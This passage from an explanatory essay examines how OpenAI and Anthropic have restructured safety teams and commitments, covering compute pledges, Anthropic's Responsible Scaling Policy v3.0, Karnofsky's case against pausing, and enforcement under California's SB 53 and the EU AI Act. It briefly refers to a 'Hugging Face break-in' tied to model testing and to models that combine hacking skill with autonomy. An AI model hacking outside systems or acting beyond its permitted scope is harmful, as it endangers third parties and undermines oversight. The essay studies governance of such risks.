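A promise like this could give a team more independence than a right to advise, because researchers with their own computing power don't have to persuade anyone that each experiment is worthwhile. But OpenAI never published how it would calculate the 20% or said what the team could do if it received less. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had been "sailing against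 the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have become less valuable as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 four years later, the team's 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 2%.

Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. The company said it would integrate the work more closely with the rest of its research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment research but left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Many of the researchers stayed and continued related work, but they no longer had a leader whose main job was to argue for their share of the computing power.

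### From AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded it when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. The team's economists moved under the company's chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. Brundage said he was transferring some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team led by Josh Achiam.

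OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Çıtak (2026) reported that OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its six or seven members to other divisions, where the company said they would do similar work. Achiam became chief futurist but had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

OpenAI can correctly say after each closure that the work continues elsewhere, but outsiders can't easily check this once the work has no team, leader or budget of its own. No public record shows what happened to the projects Brundage handed over.

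### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

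In a memo that WIRED obtained, Chen wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often. This is a reasonable argument for combining the teams. If a company releases a new model every few weeks, safety staff who first see it at the end of training have little time to find problems and almost none to fix them. Staff who work alongside the researchers can test unfinished versions and suggest changes to the training. The Next Web added that a central safety team can end up collecting colleagues' warnings that nobody acts on.

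The drawback is that Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. If they conflict, she can settle the matter herself, and Altman and the board may never hear about it. The Columbia investigators wanted to end a similar arrangement at NASA, where the people running the shuttle programme also judged whether its risks were acceptable.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the report and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Next Web added the denial to its article but noted that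 the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle the different dangers, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. Safety staff's influence depends more on whether anyone below Jain is responsible for assessing all the dangers together. Someone who sees both results might worry about a model that is fairly good at both hacking and working alone, while two specialists might each find their own result acceptable.

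Scandinaro had been OpenAI's head of preparedness for about five months when he moved to work on AI that improves itself. He was at least the third person to hold the job in less than three years. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 lets the head of preparedness propose changes to it, but that right is of little use when the post is empty, and the company's August statement named no successor.

OpenAI's decisions since July are some evidence in favour of the new structure. In August it concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and in September it gave up GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results that Jain explained in public. A company that had stopped looking for dangers would probably have done neither. But the Hugging Face break-in had made OpenAI's staff unusually alert, so it is too early to know how the structure works in a calmer year. The company has also lost many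 of the people who knew the old system. Sandhini Agarwal, who an OpenAI spokesperson said was leading the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in spring 2025, left in July 2026.

### What Anthropic's policy said before and after February 2026

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides the old commitments into plans that Anthropic will carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

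| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic uses temporary measures, or withdraws the model or deletes its weights; it pauses training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Anthropic has no general duty to pause |
| Who must be unable to steal the most dangerous models? | Hackers working for governments, at the highest thresholds | The same hackers, but only as a recommendation to the industry |
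| When does AI research ability become a concern? | When a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | When a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| What does Anthropic publish about risk? | Summaries of its reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| What do outsiders review? | Whether Anthropic followed its procedures, about once a year | The same, plus the reasoning in some Risk Reports |
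| Who approves changes to the policy? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In their assessment for GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that the new version of its rules weakened only the company's promises about future safeguards.

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists specific goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals but says they are "not hard commitments". It also says it will try not to make a goal easier just because the company can't meet it. A safety team can cite the Roadmap when it needs help from busy engineers, but missing a goal doesn't stop a launch.

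The new external review could give safety staff outside support. Reviewers receive an almost complete Risk Report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning and on what Anthropic removed from the public version. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report both covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and leaves out important information.

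Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models capable enough to compress two years of progress into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic must delay until its safety at least matches theirs. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race, because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and one competitor unable to make a strong case would be enough to void the second promise.

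### Was the old promise to pause ever binding?

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which the company widened before removing the promise. Williams and Freund found that the original 2023 policy allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its requirements if any leading competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

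Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so they could ask the board to remove the promise to pause, which would have constrained them. Nobody outside the company had to agree, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could advise against the change but not block it.

The change still took a year. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, began pushing for it in February 2025, and it took effect a year later. Karnofsky (2026) cites this delay in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as evidence that Anthropic can't revise its promises whenever it likes. A year's delay would have protected safety staff if an executive had wanted to drop a rule the week before a launch, but not if the executive had planned ahead.

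### Karnofsky's case against the pause

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023. He says their main purpose was to make companies work harder on safeguards, and that he never expected them to produce a long voluntary pause. In his view, the policy did this well for jailbreaks. Blocking them required help from many departments with different priorities, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the company had to succeed.

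The goals for more capable models had the opposite effect. The old policy seemed to require protection against government hackers at capability levels that Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Because the target looked impossible, staff had little reason to start working toward it. Karnofsky thinks people work harder toward ambitious but achievable goals, just as an amateur runner runs faster when trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

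Karnofsky's most important argument is that the rules made it harder to assess risks honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work while its competitors continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more effective than they were. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he expected the pressure to grow.

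Giving safety staff more power is difficult because the more an unwelcome test result hurts the company, the more reason leaders have to dispute it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes it easier for an evaluator to report that a risk is high, but also easier for leaders to carry on after reading the report. The Columbia board responded to similar pressure by recommending that people outside the shuttle programme make the judgement. Anthropic could have kept the pause rule and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would probably still have objected, because he thinks a pause by one company is often a bad idea even when its models are dangerous.

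Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had already been in this position. It added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help with weapons, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a pause would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

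Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, partly because its framework required it to. The delay lasted less than a month, so he could argue that it was too short to be significant. But the episode shows that a company can stop some of its work under a written rule without falling far behind.

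### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but later became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices when it couldn't meet its standards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they valued the new Risk Reports because no other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

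They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn criticism from the public and perhaps attention from regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk but defends the release would draw less. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. They suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals. OpenAI's experience with its 20% compute pledge suggests that such a commitment would also need a clear formula and someone to enforce it.

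One commenter on Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He therefore considered the change a broken promise, whatever the exception said. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people this impression. The dispute also matters for Anthropic's safety staff, some of whom may have joined or stayed partly because they believed the promise.

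Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic had let people wrongly believe the promise was binding. They understood why some people had lost trust in the company's commitments, but largely agreed with its reasons for the change. They wrote that Anthropic's ability to rebuild that trust would depend on whether it followed its new policy.

Anthropic gave its main defence in version 3.0 itself, arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is plausible, but every leading company can use it, even the least careful, because each can name a rival it considers worse.

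### When a competitor releases a risky model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception, which lets the company lower its requirements after a rival's risky release as long as it stays more protective than the rival.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. Anyone who wants such help will probably use the competitor's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 90%, still well above its rival's, would add little danger. But if every company followed this reasoning, the least careful one would gradually lower the standards of the others through steps that each looked harmless.

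The exception is harder to abuse because OpenAI must first confirm what its rival has done. That may be difficult, since Karnofsky says companies know little about one another's safeguards. Anthropic has a rule that works in the other direction, requiring it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. It doesn't have to delay a model in the meantime.

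### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping sets of rules. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 applies the relevant parts of that framework to particular legal duties.

The newer document is narrower in purpose but covers some dangers that the older one leaves out, such as harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through other policies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, so an outside rule restored to a formal document a danger that OpenAI had removed from its own framework.

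The Preparedness Framework gives the SAG a set role in reviewing models, whereas the newer governance framework calls for the group's advice only "as available and appropriate". If California's legal duty applies only to the governance framework, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without breaking the law. A regulator could argue that the Preparedness Framework's review process is still part of the company's legal promise, because the governance framework refers readers to it for the details of release decisions, but no court has settled the question.

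Anthropic also uses separate documents, calling the RSP a voluntary framework and covering its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework. This separation lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine, but the best-known promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

### Which promises can outsiders enforce?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about how well the company follows its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

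A $1 million fine is small for these companies. The Next Web put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at more than $40 billion in August 2026, so the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Several violations could lead to several fines, but the lawsuit itself is probably the greater deterrent, because it could expose internal emails and worry investors.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies show that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict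 a model or order a company to withdraw it from the European market.

The Code contains a promise similar to the one Anthropic dropped. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company judges the serious risks acceptable. The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk and can lower it, but it must justify its criteria and show its framework to the EU's AI Office. Safety staff at Anthropic who want to stop a model may therefore find stronger written support in the Code than in the company's own policy.

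Safety researchers and members of the public cannot enforce a framework in court under either system. They can report a breach, but they depend on officials to act. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

### Could enforcement lead to weaker promises?

A company that must follow its published rules has a reason to make them easy to follow. Suppose its safety team proposes promising at least four weeks of testing before each major release, and its lawyers suggest "an appropriate period" instead. If the company later launches a model after three weeks, it will have broken the first promise but could argue that it kept the second. The vaguer wording also leaves the safety team without a number to quote to the chief executive.

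Exact safety promises are riskier for a company than vague ones. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing some tests three days after a deadline in its policy. A company that did this today under a framework covered by SB 53 could be fined, but one that had promised only to test "regularly" would not have broken its promise. OpenAI has already defended one release, GPT-5.3-Codex, by calling the relevant rule ambiguous.

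There is little direct evidence that SB 53 has caused companies to weaken their promises. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had started pushing for the change seven months before the law passed. He attributed it to competition, unrealistic goals and pressure on risk assessments, not to the threat of fines. There is better evidence, in the separate compliance documents, that companies now think carefully about which promises a regulator can enforce.

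Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements that a company can't weaken on its own. SB 53 lists the subjects a company's framework must cover but lets the company choose its thresholds and safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor leading models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Such a rule would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it would require OpenAI's competitors to pay for monitoring too.

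OpenAI may soon have to choose between exact and vague wording in its own rules. On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement-learning run. The paper called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. If that framework specifies what the documents must prove and who has to approve them, safety staff could use it to stop a training run. If it requires only appropriate documentation, managers could comply by writing a few pages while the run continues.
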